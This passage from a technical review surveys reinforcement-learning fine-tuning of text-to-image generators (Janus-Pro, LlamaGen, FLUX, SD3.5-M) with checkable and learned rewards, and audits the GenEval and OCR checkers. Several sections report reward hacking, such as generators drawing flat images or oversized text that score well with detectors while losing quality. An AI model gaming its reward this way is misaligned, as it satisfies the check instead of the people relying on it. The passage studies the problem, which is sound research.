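Selection could explain more on position prompts, which SD3.5-M passes 24 percent of the time, because the failing images there would need to be only about twice as varied as the passing ones. But roughly half of GenEval's prompts are of types that SD3.5-M already passes at least 78 percent of the time, so selection alone can hardly halve the average.

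The timing also suggests that variety did not fall only because failing images disappeared. If it had, variety should have fallen gradually as the pass rate rose. In the RAM run with β = 1, most of the drop in variety came within 30 steps, while the pass rate took between 100 and 210 steps to reach 0.95, depending on the seed.

Training with Flow-GRPO on GenEval prompts also reduced image diversity on DrawBench, from 0.274 to 0.189, even though no check had ever scored the DrawBench prompts. The theory predicts no such drop because it treats each prompt separately, but the narrowing spread to other prompts through the shared network.

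The individual pictures show a loss of variation in features that a counting rule ignores. For a prompt with four clocks, Passaro and colleagues found that SD3.5-M varied the clocks' colors and mixed Roman with Arabic numerals. They found that RAM lost this variation, while the MMD and similar terms kept more of it.

A likely cause is that training uses only small samples of the distribution. At a pass rate of 24 percent, a group of 24 contains about six correct images. The update reinforces those six along with their incidental backgrounds and camera angles, so the generator already favors those backgrounds and angles when it produces the next group. The KL penalty would undo these accidental preferences at the ideal optimum, but in practice it acts on the sampling path, and the strongest penalty that still allows a GenEval score of 0.95 undoes only some of them.

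A direct test would take little work because Passaro and colleagues already have 64 images from SD3.5-M for every prompt. Running the GenEval checker on them and measuring the diversity of those that pass would give the right baseline. Even at a pass rate of 24 percent, about 15 images would remain for each prompt, or 105 pairs to compare.

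## Training experiments on autoregressive models

Researchers applied GRPO to autoregressive image models slightly before they applied it to flow-matching ones, and the first rewards were not checkable. *SimpleAR* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), which appeared a month before Flow-GRPO, trained generators with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and compared the CLIP score and HPS v2 as rewards. The comparison is unusually clean because HPS v2 is the same CLIP network after fine-tuning on human choices.

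| Generator | GenEval before GRPO | Trained on HPS v2 | Trained on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Fine-tuning CLIP on human preferences apparently made it a little less useful as a reward for getting objects right, which fits the instructions HPS v2 annotators received. Neither reward improved position accuracy much. The smaller model's rose from 22 percent to 23 percent with HPS v2 and to 26 percent with CLIP.

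In *T2I-R1*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) added a checkable part to the reward. They trained Janus-Pro to describe the planned picture in words before generating the image tokens, and used GRPO to reinforce both. They considered it "infeasible" to assess images by predefined rules, so they averaged the outputs of four networks: HPS; a model that answers questions about the objects in the picture; ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether image and prompt match; and Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in free text.

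Only the Grounding DINO part of the reward is checkable. If the prompt gives a number, an object earns credit only when the detector finds exactly that many, with no partial credit for a close count. If the prompt gives an arrangement, 40 percent of the reward depends on finding the objects and 60 percent on their positions, so an image that includes both a dog and a bench but puts the dog on the wrong side earns 0.4.

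T2I-R1 scored 13 percent higher than Janus-Pro on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of prompts about attributes, numbers and relations that also supplied training prompts. On GenEval, however, its overall score was only 0.79, compared with 0.78 for the original 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, and its counting accuracy fell from 56 to 53 percent, according to *STAGE* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). An all-or-nothing counting reward seems too weak to teach counting when it is only part of an average.

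### Learned scorers and lost variety

Yuan and colleagues trained LlamaGen with a reward that added up the CLIP score, HPS v2, an image-quality rating from the MANIQA network, and a verdict on realism from a small vision-language model. None of these is a checkable reward. The GenEval score rose only from 0.306 to 0.324. Accuracy improved on single objects, counts and colors, but stayed at 26 percent on two objects and 4 percent on position.

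They also left out one kind of reward at a time:

| Rewards used | GenEval | HPS v2 on DrawBench |
|---|---|---|
| none (original LlamaGen) | 0.306 | 0.153 |
| all | 0.324 | 0.208 |
| all but CLIP and HPS v2 | 0.225 | 0.203 |
| all but MANIQA | 0.254 | 0.206 |
| all but the realism judge | 0.260 | 0.209 |

In each of the last three runs, the generator got worse at drawing the requested objects while its HPS v2 score rose by about a third, even in the run that did not train on HPS v2. FLUX showed the same pattern when DanceGRPO trained it on HPS. A higher score from one learned scorer is therefore poor evidence that a generator follows prompts better, even if that scorer was not used in training.

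The total reward kept rising after the images had begun to deteriorate, so Yuan and colleagues evaluated an early checkpoint from step 300. They also trained LlamaGen to draw ImageNet categories, which let them measure recall, the share of the variety in real photographs that the generated images cover. Recall fell from 0.46 to 0.40 with a KL penalty and to 0.32 without one.

Baran, Kandemir and Cinbis (2026), in *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards*, tried to prevent this loss with a reward for the whole set of images. They start from the Fréchet distance, here between generated and real images (FID). Each image's reward is its own contribution to closing that distance:

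r_j = FID(all images except j) − FID(all images)

Take a single feature with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in real photographs, and suppose four generated images have values of 2, 4, 4 and 6. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation 1.41, so the distance is 1.34. Without the image at 6 it would be 3.90, and that image earns +2.55. The image at 2 earns −0.11, and each image at 4 earns −0.21. The image at 2 is further from the real average than the two at 4, but it loses less because it adds spread. (In training, a running average over many batches replaces the four images.)

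The full reward also includes the CLIP score and HPS v2, and the training loss adds a bonus for keeping token choices random. On LlamaGen with ImageNet categories, the results were:

| Model | FID (lower is better) | Recall | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 4.64 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| trained on CLIP and HPS v2 | 6.37 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| with the distribution reward and randomness bonus | 3.83 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

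FID is a biased measure here because the reward contains a version of it. Recall and DreamSim overlap less with the reward, and both returned to their original values. The KL penalty was still needed alongside the distribution reward, since FID rose to 10.14 when Baran and colleagues removed the penalty. Their distribution reward resembles the terms that Passaro and colleagues added to flow-matching training, but it compares the output with real photographs instead of the base model's images.

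### Janus-Pro under four rewards

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, January 2026) is the closest autoregressive counterpart to Flow-GRPO's comparison of rewards. It trained the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro separately on HPS, on Grounding DINO, on ORM, and on HPS and Grounding DINO together. All four runs used T2I-R1's prompts and lasted about 3,000 steps.

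| Training reward | What rose | What fell | Typical look |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | detector score, ORM | vivid backgrounds, saturated color |
| Grounding DINO | detector score | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | plain scenes centered on the objects |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | plain scenes centered on the objects |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | both, more moderately | no clear fall | still saturated |

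PickScore, UnifiedReward and a question-answering score showed no steady trend under any reward. The larger Janus-Pro, with 7 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

ORM is a learned network with no separate rule, but training with it produced images that looked like those from the detector reward and unlike those from HPS. ORM and the detector both score how well the image matches the prompt. What the reward measured seems to have affected the look of the images more than whether a fixed rule computed it.

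The metrics in the HPS run began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. This fits the prediction that a learned scorer keeps changing the model when there is little left to gain, although a single run per reward can't establish it. DeQA and aesthetic scores fell when the detector was the reward, which resembles what Liu and colleagues saw when they trained on GenEval without a KL penalty. Hong and colleagues did not vary the penalty, so a stronger one might have prevented these declines.

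### Deformed objects

Under all four rewards, Janus-Pro produced bent tennis rackets, doubled limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to test whether the rewards detect such defects. The images in each pair share a prompt, and people had labeled one intact and the other deformed.

| Scorer | Intact image higher | Tie | Deformed image higher |
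|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

Hong and colleagues count a tie as half right, which gives HPS an accuracy of 53 percent and the detector 58 percent. HPS never ties and its accuracy is close to chance, whereas the detector gives both images the same score 71 percent of the time. In the 59 cases where the detector's scores differ, the intact image scores higher in 46.

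In GRPO, two images that the detector scores equally get equal advantages, so the detector mostly neither encourages nor discourages deformities. HPS scores such images differently, so its almost random preferences between them affect the advantages.

The experiment does not show that training caused the deformities. Hong and colleagues present examples but do not count how often the deformities occur before and after training. Their curves show that none of the four rewards meaningfully improved the score from ArtifactReward, their own detector of such defects. The original Janus-Pro may already have drawn many deformed objects, such as bent rackets, that training failed to correct.

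ArtifactReward prompts a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a question about whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". An automatic procedure rewrote the question, without retraining the model, until it best separated about 200 labeled images. The 80 percent accuracy on the 202 pairs may be somewhat optimistic because the tuning images were of the same kind as those in the pairs.

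Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of the training rewards. They tested the results on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require some knowledge of the world, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as judge. The realism scores were:

| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original Janus-Pro) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
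| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every case. The overall WISE score, 70 percent of which is fidelity to the prompt, rose less. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.359 to 0.380 under HPS and from 0.329 to 0.382 under the detector. Under HPS, the aesthetic part fell from 0.61 to 0.55, probably because the colors became less garish. Both ArtifactReward and the WISE judge are multimodal language models, so some of the gain may reflect biases they share.

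In the two columns without ArtifactReward, every reward made the small model more realistic, but HPS and the detector made the large one less realistic. DanceGRPO reports a similar pattern on GenEval, where HPS improved the weak Stable Diffusion 1.4 but harmed FLUX. Experiments on weak models therefore probably understate how much these rewards can harm strong ones.

### GenEval rules on image tokens

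Ma and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on the GenEval rules with partial credit, as Flow-GRPO did for SD3.5-M. Plain GRPO raised the GenEval score from 0.78 to 0.86 in 1,600 steps, with groups of eight images and β = 0.03. But training was unstable. With a high learning rate or a weak KL penalty, the score leveled off and familiar objects such as bicycles lost their shape. Ma and colleagues attribute the instability to two problems with image tokens.

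They call the first one contradictory gradients. Suppose one image shows four giraffes and has an advantage of +1.41, while another shows two and has an advantage of −1.41, and both have the same blue sky in the top left corner. GRPO makes the sky tokens of the first image more probable and those of the second less probable. If the tokens are identical, the two updates largely cancel. But often the tokens differ and decode to nearly the same blue, so training shifts probability from the second image's sky tokens to the first's, even though this choice has nothing to do with the number of giraffes. Over many updates, such shifts distort what the model learned in pretraining.

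The remedy gives each token its own weight. It compares the token's vector in the image tokenizer with the vectors at the same position in images whose advantages have the opposite sign. The more similar the vectors are, the smaller the token's share of the advantage and the heavier its KL penalty. Regions that look alike across the images, such as the sky, then barely change, and most of the update applies to the regions that differ.

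The second problem concerns entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens:

H_t = −Σ p(x)·ln p(x)

It is 0 if one token is certain, 0.69 if two are equally likely and 2.3 if ten are. The GenEval rule often gives the same score to very different images, so it has little say over whether the model becomes more or less certain of its tokens. In the GenEval run, entropy swung up and down and the KL divergence from the base model grew quickly. To steady it, Ma and colleagues add an extra reward to the highest-scoring images in each group:

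0.4 / (1 + (H_ref − H)²)

where H and H_ref are the average entropies of the current and base models on that image's tokens. An image earns the full 0.4 if the two agree and 0.2 if they differ by one nat.

With this bonus, the generator keeps training even after every image in a group gets a perfect score on the check. If all eight images have four giraffes, they tie for the top score and all receive the bonus, so small differences in entropy decide their advantages.

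| Model | GenEval | Counting | Position | ImageReward | Numeracy on T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 7B | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.442 |
| plain GRPO | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.439 |
| with entropy reward | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.477 |
| with both remedies | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.528 |

The best saved model with both remedies scored 0.89 on GenEval. Those last few points are less impressive than the results in the two columns on the right, which measure things the reward did not cover. Plain GRPO lowered ImageReward, and none of its large gain in counting on GenEval prompts carried over to number prompts from T2I-CompBench. With both remedies, part of the gain carried over.

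The entropy reward helped most on the smaller Janus-Pro. With the settings chosen for the large model, plain GRPO lowered its GenEval score from 0.64 to 0.57. Adding the entropy reward raised the score to 0.78, and using both remedies raised it to 0.80. Ma and colleagues suspect that the settings caused the drop, so it doesn't show that small models can't learn from checkable rewards.

One of their tests also bears on groups in which every image gets the same reward, where only the KL penalty acts. Ma and colleagues switched the penalty off there. Without the entropy reward, this lowered the GenEval score from 0.86 to 0.81, and position accuracy fell to 0.71, below where it started. Groups that teach nothing about the task may still be useful for holding the model in place. (ImageReward was higher in this run, at 0.76, so the pictures did not suffer along with the accuracy.)

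### Text and mixed rewards in STAGE

Ma and colleagues applied the same methods to two other rewards, but used the entropy reward only with GenEval. With the OCR reward, Janus-Pro's text accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.46 under plain GRPO and to 0.49 with token weighting. These gains are large, but Janus-Pro still finished below the starting accuracy of SD3.5-M, which rose from 0.59 to 0.92 on the same prompts.

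The mixed reward combined HPS, Grounding DINO and a question-answering model, and training used T2I-R1's prompts. ImageReward rose from 0.76 to 0.93 under plain GRPO and to 0.98 with token weighting, while DeQA rose from 3.53 to 3.65 under plain GRPO and to 3.69 with token weighting. Under plain GRPO, the numeracy score on T2I-CompBench rose from 0.442 to 0.590, but counting on GenEval rose only from 0.56 to 0.57. The GenEval reward produced the opposite pattern, so in both runs counting improved almost only on the kind of prompt used in training.

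Entropy declined smoothly under the OCR and mixed rewards but swung under GenEval. The OCR reward is also checkable, so checkability alone does not explain the swings. Ma and colleagues attribute them to the coarse steps of the GenEval rule, and an OCR reward does distinguish images more finely because it changes with every character. However, the GenEval run also used a learning rate five times as high as the other two runs. Repeating it at the lower rate would show how much of the instability comes from the rule.

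### Training the tokens and freezing the decoder

Chen, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *BLIP3o-NEXT*, used only checkable rewards. Their 3-billion-parameter model has an autoregressive part that generates 729 image tokens and a diffusion part that turns the internal states behind those tokens into the finished picture. GRPO updated the autoregressive part and left the diffusion part frozen. This let the researchers reuse software built for language models and avoid backpropagating through many denoising steps.

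One run used the GenEval reward and another used the OCR reward, both with Flow-GRPO's prompts. The model trained with the GenEval reward scored 0.91 on GenEval, with 92 percent accuracy on position and 88 percent on counting. The report includes no GenEval score from just before GRPO, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The evidence for text rendering is a rising reward curve and a few examples.

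Freezing the decoder could protect image quality while the generator learns to place objects correctly, because training cannot change the part that renders texture and light. The generator could still degrade images by sending the decoder unfamiliar combinations of tokens. Comparing image-quality scores from before and after training would help to settle this, but Chen and colleagues do not report them. They conclude that designing rewards is harder than choosing the algorithm, and that no available reward balances quality, fidelity and preference well.

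### A model that counts its own objects

Mondal, Nag and Dutta (2026), in *ABACUS*, took the counter from inside the model. They started from UniLIP, a 3-billion-parameter model that both describes and generates images, and first trained its language branch to count, using 2 million annotated images. They then froze that branch and used it to count the objects in images from the generation branch. (The generation branch is a diffusion model, so GRPO changes no image tokens here. The experiment belongs with the others because a token-based language model supplies the reward.)

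If the prompt asks for c objects and the language branch counts ĉ, the reward is

exp(−|ĉ − c| / c) + 0.1 × aesthetic score

When the prompt asks for four giraffes, the first term is 1 for an image with four, 0.78 for three and 0.61 for two, which is slightly more partial credit than GenEval gives. The second term is the LAION predictor's aesthetic score. Despite its small weight, this score alone determines the advantages once all eight images in a group have the right count.

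Mondal and colleagues tested exact counts on the CoCoCount number prompts, using a separate detector, YOLOv9, to check the results. Supervised training alone gave 45 percent accuracy. GRPO with an external counter raised it to 62 percent, and GRPO with the model's own counter to 71 percent.

A count by the model itself qualifies as a check because it meets the definition of a detector-based check and the counting network stays fixed while the generator trains. If the two were trained together, they could come to make the same errors, and the count would no longer qualify.

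The language branch that counts the objects also guides the generator, so the two may still make the same errors where an outside detector would not. The counter has an average error of 3.4 on photographs containing fewer than ten objects. Even so, people who counted the objects in the generated CoCoCount images found the right number in 77 percent of them, more than YOLOv9 did. This is good evidence that the generator learned to draw the right number of objects, not just to get high scores from its counter.

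The counter relies on visible object centers, however, and Mondal and colleagues noticed that the generator tends to keep centers visible even where objects overlap. They regard this as more realistic. It is also an example of a checker influencing image features that the prompt did not specify.

The gain over the external counter may come from accuracy and not from self-judgment, since the counting branch had been trained on 2 million annotated images and may simply have been the better counter. This is a simpler explanation than the paper's, which is that the two branches improve together. The paper's explanation is hard to accept because the counting branch was frozen. Training another generator with the same frozen counter would distinguish between the two explanations.

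### What tokens change

Several results agree with those on flow-matching models. Training on GenEval rules raises the GenEval score to around 0.9 for both kinds of generator, with large gains in counting and position that learned scorers don't produce. Training on HPS makes colors unnatural and lowers object accuracy in both FLUX and Janus-Pro. Learned scorers also reduce variety in both families, though the KL penalty limits the decline and a distribution-level reward can restore much of the lost variety. It is less clear how much variety autoregressive models lose when trained on checkable rewards, because Ma and colleagues give examples but no measurements.

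The entropy problem is more specific to token models. In Flow-GRPO, the noise level fixes the width of the bell curve at every step, so training can move only its center. In a token model, training can also sharpen or flatten the whole distribution, and a coarse reward gives almost no guidance on how sharp it should be. Shifts between interchangeable tokens also depend on a discrete vocabulary. However, both families share the underlying cause, since a flow-matching model also applies one advantage to the whole image, including both the sky and the giraffes.

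None of these studies changes only the architecture. Flow-GRPO and STAGE, for example, also differ in base model, image size, group size, learning rate and KL penalty. Any of these differences could explain the gap in text accuracy, 0.92 against 0.49, as could a tokenizer that blurs small letters before GRPO begins. A model like BLIP3o-NEXT would allow a narrower comparison because it contains both kinds of generator. One run could train only its autoregressive part and another only its diffusion part, using the same prompts and the same check, and the two could then be compared at equal reward.

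## Audits of the detectors and text readers behind the checks

Most of the GenEval and text scores reported so far come from the same programs that supplied the training rewards. When such a score rises from 0.63 to 0.95, the generator may be drawing more of the requested objects, or it may be drawing them in a way the detector recognizes more easily. Distinguishing between the two requires an evaluation that doesn't rely on the reward programs.

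### Inside the GenEval checker

Object detection comes first, so its mistakes affect every later stage. The detector, Mask2Former, was trained on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and recognizes only the 80 kinds of object labeled there, so it can count people but not the fingers on a hand. Ghosh and colleagues noticed that it has trouble with clip art, which looks unlike its training photographs. It may also put several overlapping objects of the same kind into one box.

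The detector's confidence threshold is 0.9 for counting prompts and 0.3 for other prompts. The stricter threshold was chosen by comparing the results with human judgments. At 0.3, the agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.37, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. At 0.9, it was 0.65. But a high threshold can also exclude objects that are in the image. If a fifth giraffe stands half behind a tree and the detector gives it a confidence of 0.8, the image passes as having four.

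The benchmark sets no upper limit on the number of objects except in the counting prompts, so a picture of three books and two laptops passes when the prompt asks for a book and a laptop.

The list of color names CLIP chooses from omits gray, because gray objects are hard to tell from black or white ones, so a gray dog can pass as black. Cropping the object and painting out the background raised kappa from 0.01 to 0.49 on prompts with two colored objects, compared with 0.65 between two annotators. These steps work less well for objects with holes, such as a bicycle wheel, because the outline may include the holes and whatever shows through them.

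The position rule requires a margin between the box centers. Object B counts as being to the right of object A if

x_B > x_A + 0.1·(w_A + w_B)

where x is the horizontal position of a box's center and w is its width. The other directions work the same way, with heights for above and below. Ghosh and colleagues added the margin because people don't see merged or nearly merged objects as side by side. Since each direction uses only one axis, a bird high above a bench and somewhat to the right of its center passes as being to the right of the bench.

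The rule can also reject correct pictures. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a suitcase under a table. If the table is 300 pixels tall and the suitcase, standing on the same floor, is 230, their centers are 35 pixels apart vertically. This is less than the margin of 53, so the rule does not count the suitcase as below the table.

### What the OCR reward forgives

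The OCR reward depends on the number of wrong characters, not on how they change the meaning. If the prompt asks for NOW OPEN and the sign reads NOT OPEN, one character in eight is wrong and the reward is 0.875. Font, size, slant and placement affect the reward only if they make the text harder for the OCR model to recognize.

The published formula penalizes extra characters as much as wrong ones. If the request is OPEN and the text reader finds OPEN 24H, the four added characters (counting the space) reduce the reward to 0. One implementation ignores extra text, capitalization and spacing, so it gives full reward to the same sign, and also to a wall with the word painted all over it. Text accuracy figures from two projects can therefore measure different things.

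### The checker against people in 2023

Ghosh and colleagues tested their checker on 1,200 images. A third were generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, a third by another open generator, IF-XL, and a third were retrieved from the web dataset LAION-5B. Five crowdworkers examined each image. They first listed the objects they could see, then answered questions about number, color and position, and rated how well the image fit the prompt.

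The checker agreed with an annotator 83 percent of the time, and two annotators agreed with each other 88 percent of the time. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, the checker matched them in 91 percent of cases. The results by type of prompt were:

| Prompt type | Checker and annotator agree | Two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|
| single object | 95% | 99% |
| two objects | 80% | 87% |
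| counting | 82% | 90% |
| one colored object | 81% | 85% |
| position | 82% | 80% |
| two colored objects | 80% | 85% |

Raw agreement can be misleading. Nearly all single-object images were correct, so a checker that passed every one would have scored about as well, and kappa on them was about 0. A plain CLIP similarity score, with a threshold tuned for each type of prompt, reached 80 percent agreement overall but only 68 percent on position.

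The checker may also have been too strict from the start. People accepted 57 percent of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 images and 72 percent of the IF-XL images, but the checker's scores for these generators were 50 and 61 percent. (The annotators saw images for only 100 of the 553 prompts, so part of the gap could be chance.)

The GenEval checker was still much better than the learned preference scorers at judging whether an image fits its prompt. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) compared many automatic judges with human ratings of GenEval images, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The checker reached 0.48, HPS v2 0.32 and PickScore 0.28. The 0.48 probably understates the checker's accuracy, because a pass-or-fail verdict can't closely match a graded rating. The paper, which introduces its own judge, also shows distorted images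 that get high GenEval scores.

### Drift on newer generators

Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison two years later with eight generators. They had three people judge an image for each of the 553 prompts, and again with longer, rewritten prompts for the six generators that had been trained on such prompts. This came to 23,226 annotations. The annotators answered separate questions about fit to the prompt and image quality, so that an ugly but correct picture would still count as correct. With the original prompts, the scores were:

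| Generator | Checker | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The checker stayed the same while the images it checks changed. In one example, it accepts a dining table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labels one generated by Bagel a bench. Unlike Bagel's table, dining tables in MS COCO usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them.

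For Gemini, the gap is 17.7 percentage points, far more than the two or three points typically claimed as a new generator's improvement over old ones. People rank Gemini first among the eight, but the checker's error drops it to third.

The checker rejected 24.6 percent of Gemini's images, while people rejected only 6.9 percent. Even if the checker caught every image that people rejected, the difference of 17.7 points means that people accepted at least 72 percent of the images it rejected.

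Once a generator is nearly perfect, a checker's mistakes can supply the whole training signal. The earlier calculation of this effect assumed that the detector wrongly fails 1 percent of correct images, but for Gemini's images the true figure is at least 19 percent. If these mistakes fell at random, over 99 percent of groups of 24 correct images would contain at least one, and training would never run out of signal. In practice the mistakes probably cluster on certain objects and viewpoints, so some prompts would give no signal and others would keep pushing the generator toward pictures that look like those in MS COCO.

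Flow-GRPO raised SD3.5-M's score by 32 points, and some of that gain could come from drawing more recognizable objects. SD3.5-M was not in the study, but the checker scored its two closest relatives 5 and 7 points lower than people did. Unless many wrong rejections and wrong passes canceled each other out, most of the gain must be real improvement or wrong passes that appeared during training. Neither human study can rule out the latter, because neither compared a generator before and after it trained on the check. In ABACUS, human counters found more correct images than the detector did, which is some reassurance about counting.

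### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

GenEval was also close to its ceiling. With rewritten prompts, people accepted between 94.8 and 96.7 percent of the images from the four newest generators. Kamath and colleagues therefore wrote a harder benchmark, GenEval 2, with 800 prompts built from templates. The prompts use 40 objects (half of them from outside MS COCO), 18 attributes (colors, materials and patterns), nine relations and numbers from two to seven. The relations include "behind," "in front of" and verbs such as "chasing."

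Each prompt contains three to ten requirements, which the paper calls atoms, and there are 100 prompts at each length. One of the longest asks for "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants."

People checked each atom in half the benchmark. The best generator, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 85 percent of atoms right but only 36 percent of prompts entirely right. This is close to the roughly 38 percent we would expect if each atom independently had an 85 percent chance of being right.

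The new judge, Soft-TIFA, replaces the detector with Qwen3-VL, an open model that answers questions about images. A template turns each atom into a question, and the judge records the probability p that the model gives to the right answer. For N atoms, the two scores are

atom score = (p_1 + … + p_N) / N

prompt score = (p_1 · p_2 · … · p_N)^(1/N)

The prompt score is a geometric mean, so a single low probability lowers it more than it lowers the atom score. For example, the prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven atoms. If an image has five bicycles, and the model gives 0.05 for there being four and 0.95 for each of the other atoms, the atom score is 0.82 and the prompt score is 0.62.

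Soft-TIFA ranks images well. It scores an image that people accepted above one they rejected 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent for VQAScore, which uses the same model with a single question about the whole prompt. Marjit and colleagues' comparison supports this. On the original GenEval images, GenEval 2's judge had a correlation of 0.60 with human judgments, while the old checker had 0.48.

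Soft-TIFA's overall score level is less accurate. Its average prompt score for Gemini is 44.6, but people found only 31.0 percent of Gemini's images completely correct. The score is higher because images with errors can earn partial credit, such as the 0.62 given to the example with the wrong number of bicycles. Soft-TIFA overrates Gemini by 13.6 points, whereas the old checker underrated it by 17.7 on easier prompts.

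GRPO depends more on how the images in a group rank against each other than on their absolute scores. But probabilities almost never tie, so a soft judge, like HPS, would keep driving training after every image in a group is correct. Rounding each answer to yes or no would give those images equal scores, so the group would no longer drive training.

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether the new judge would drift, using three versions of the Qwen model released between August 2024 and September 2025. VQAScore agreed less with people when the images came from generators newer than its underlying model. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less, perhaps because a simple question about one object is easier to answer for unfamiliar images. They expect that Soft-TIFA could still drift over a longer period.

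### A second model's opinion of the rejections

In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) used a model to judge the old checker's rejections. EPIC improves images from a generator without training it. It turns the prompt into a fixed list of requirements and checks each image against them, then edits the image or generates a new one until every requirement is met or the budget runs out.

The GenEval checker rejected 227 of EPIC's images, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them, or 84 percent, met the requirements. GPT-5.5 accepted all 16 rejected images for two-object prompts, 35 of 41 for counting prompts and 29 of 41 for prompts about single colored objects. In several cases the detector had missed an object, such as a baseball bat or a backpack.

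Such verdicts show where two models disagree and give people a short list of images to review, but they can't settle which model is right. The checker had rejected every image in the sample, so a judge that approved everything would have overturned 100 percent of the rejections. Adding images that people had already labeled as wrong would show how lenient GPT-5.5 is. Because the audit left out images the checker had accepted, it doesn't estimate how often the checker passes a wrong image, the kind of error a generator can learn to exploit.

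EPIC's images are an unusual sample too, because most had already passed EPIC's checks. The result is also convenient for EPIC, which scored 90.0 on GenEval when two rivals scored over 96. The rivals used the same generator and checker, so the checker's mistakes didn't keep them from a high score. Still, the 84 percent figure is believable, since the human study implies at least 72 percent for Gemini.

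Mun and colleagues also audited EPIC's own checker, which combines newer tools, including the detector SAM 3. This time the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, saw 1,000 images and requirements without the checker's decisions. When the checker passed a requirement, the judge agreed 92 percent of the time (88 percent for counts). But the checker was evidently still strict despite its newer detector. It passed only 62 percent of the requirements that the judge considered met, partly because it may answer "uncertain."

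General-purpose judges are not an obvious improvement either. EPIC's GenEval 2 score fell from 71 to 64 when a single multimodal language model did all the checking. However, EPIC uses its checker only to decide when to try again, and training a generator would be a harder test of either kind of checker.

### What trained generators do with the gaps

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on the OCR and GenEval rewards. In one example, the text reader misreads a sign's correct but slanted lettering and scores it 0.5, while Flow-GRPO's version scores 1.0 with large, straight letters that crowd out the rest of the scene. In another, a map with a title became a giant banner with no map. On the GenEval object task, images lost most of their detail and eventually became "almost flat drawings."

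They were comparing a rival method with their own, GDRO, which learns from a fixed set of images generated in advance. They also chose the settings for both. Their user study is harder to dismiss than the examples. For each of 20 sets of images, 21 people picked a winner for text accuracy, fit to the prompt and quality:

| Model | OCR score | Best text | Best fit | Best quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
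| FLUX.1-dev | 0.58 | 2% | 27% | 33% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5% | 33% | 34% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier | 0.87 | 4% | 17% | 18% |
| Flow-GRPO, later | 0.95 | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| tie among the trained models | – | 83% | 14% | 7% |

People saw hardly any difference in text accuracy between the trained models, but image quality clearly fell over the last eight points of OCR score. Twenty sets are too few to detect a small gain in spelling, but the loss of quality is large. GDRO and the earlier Flow-GRPO model have the same OCR score but very different quality, so a model can reach that score without losing as much quality. A stronger KL penalty might also have reduced the loss, as it did in Liu and colleagues' runs.

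An automatic scorer would have missed part of the problem. On the object task, UnifiedReward's rating for fit to the prompt rose from 3.30 to 3.45 as the images became flatter, because GenEval prompts mention only the objects. Its style rating fell from 3.24 to 3.09. GDRO's images also lost some style, but less.

*DualHeads* (Zhu, Tsonis and colleagues, 2026) describes similar pictures from other rival methods, with isolated objects on plain backgrounds and text on flat black plates. That paper also promotes its own method. The earlier report by Zhu, Wang and colleagues is the most convincing of this kind because it concerns their own method, which produced plain text on flat backgrounds when they loosened its constraints.

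Large, straight letters are easier for the text reader to recognize. The flat drawings are harder to explain, because Ghosh and colleagues found that the detector handles clip art badly. Plain backgrounds and well-separated objects may help the detector enough to make up for the unfamiliar style. Or the images may lose detail because nothing in the reward preserves it. Running the checker on the same objects with and without their backgrounds would help decide between these explanations.

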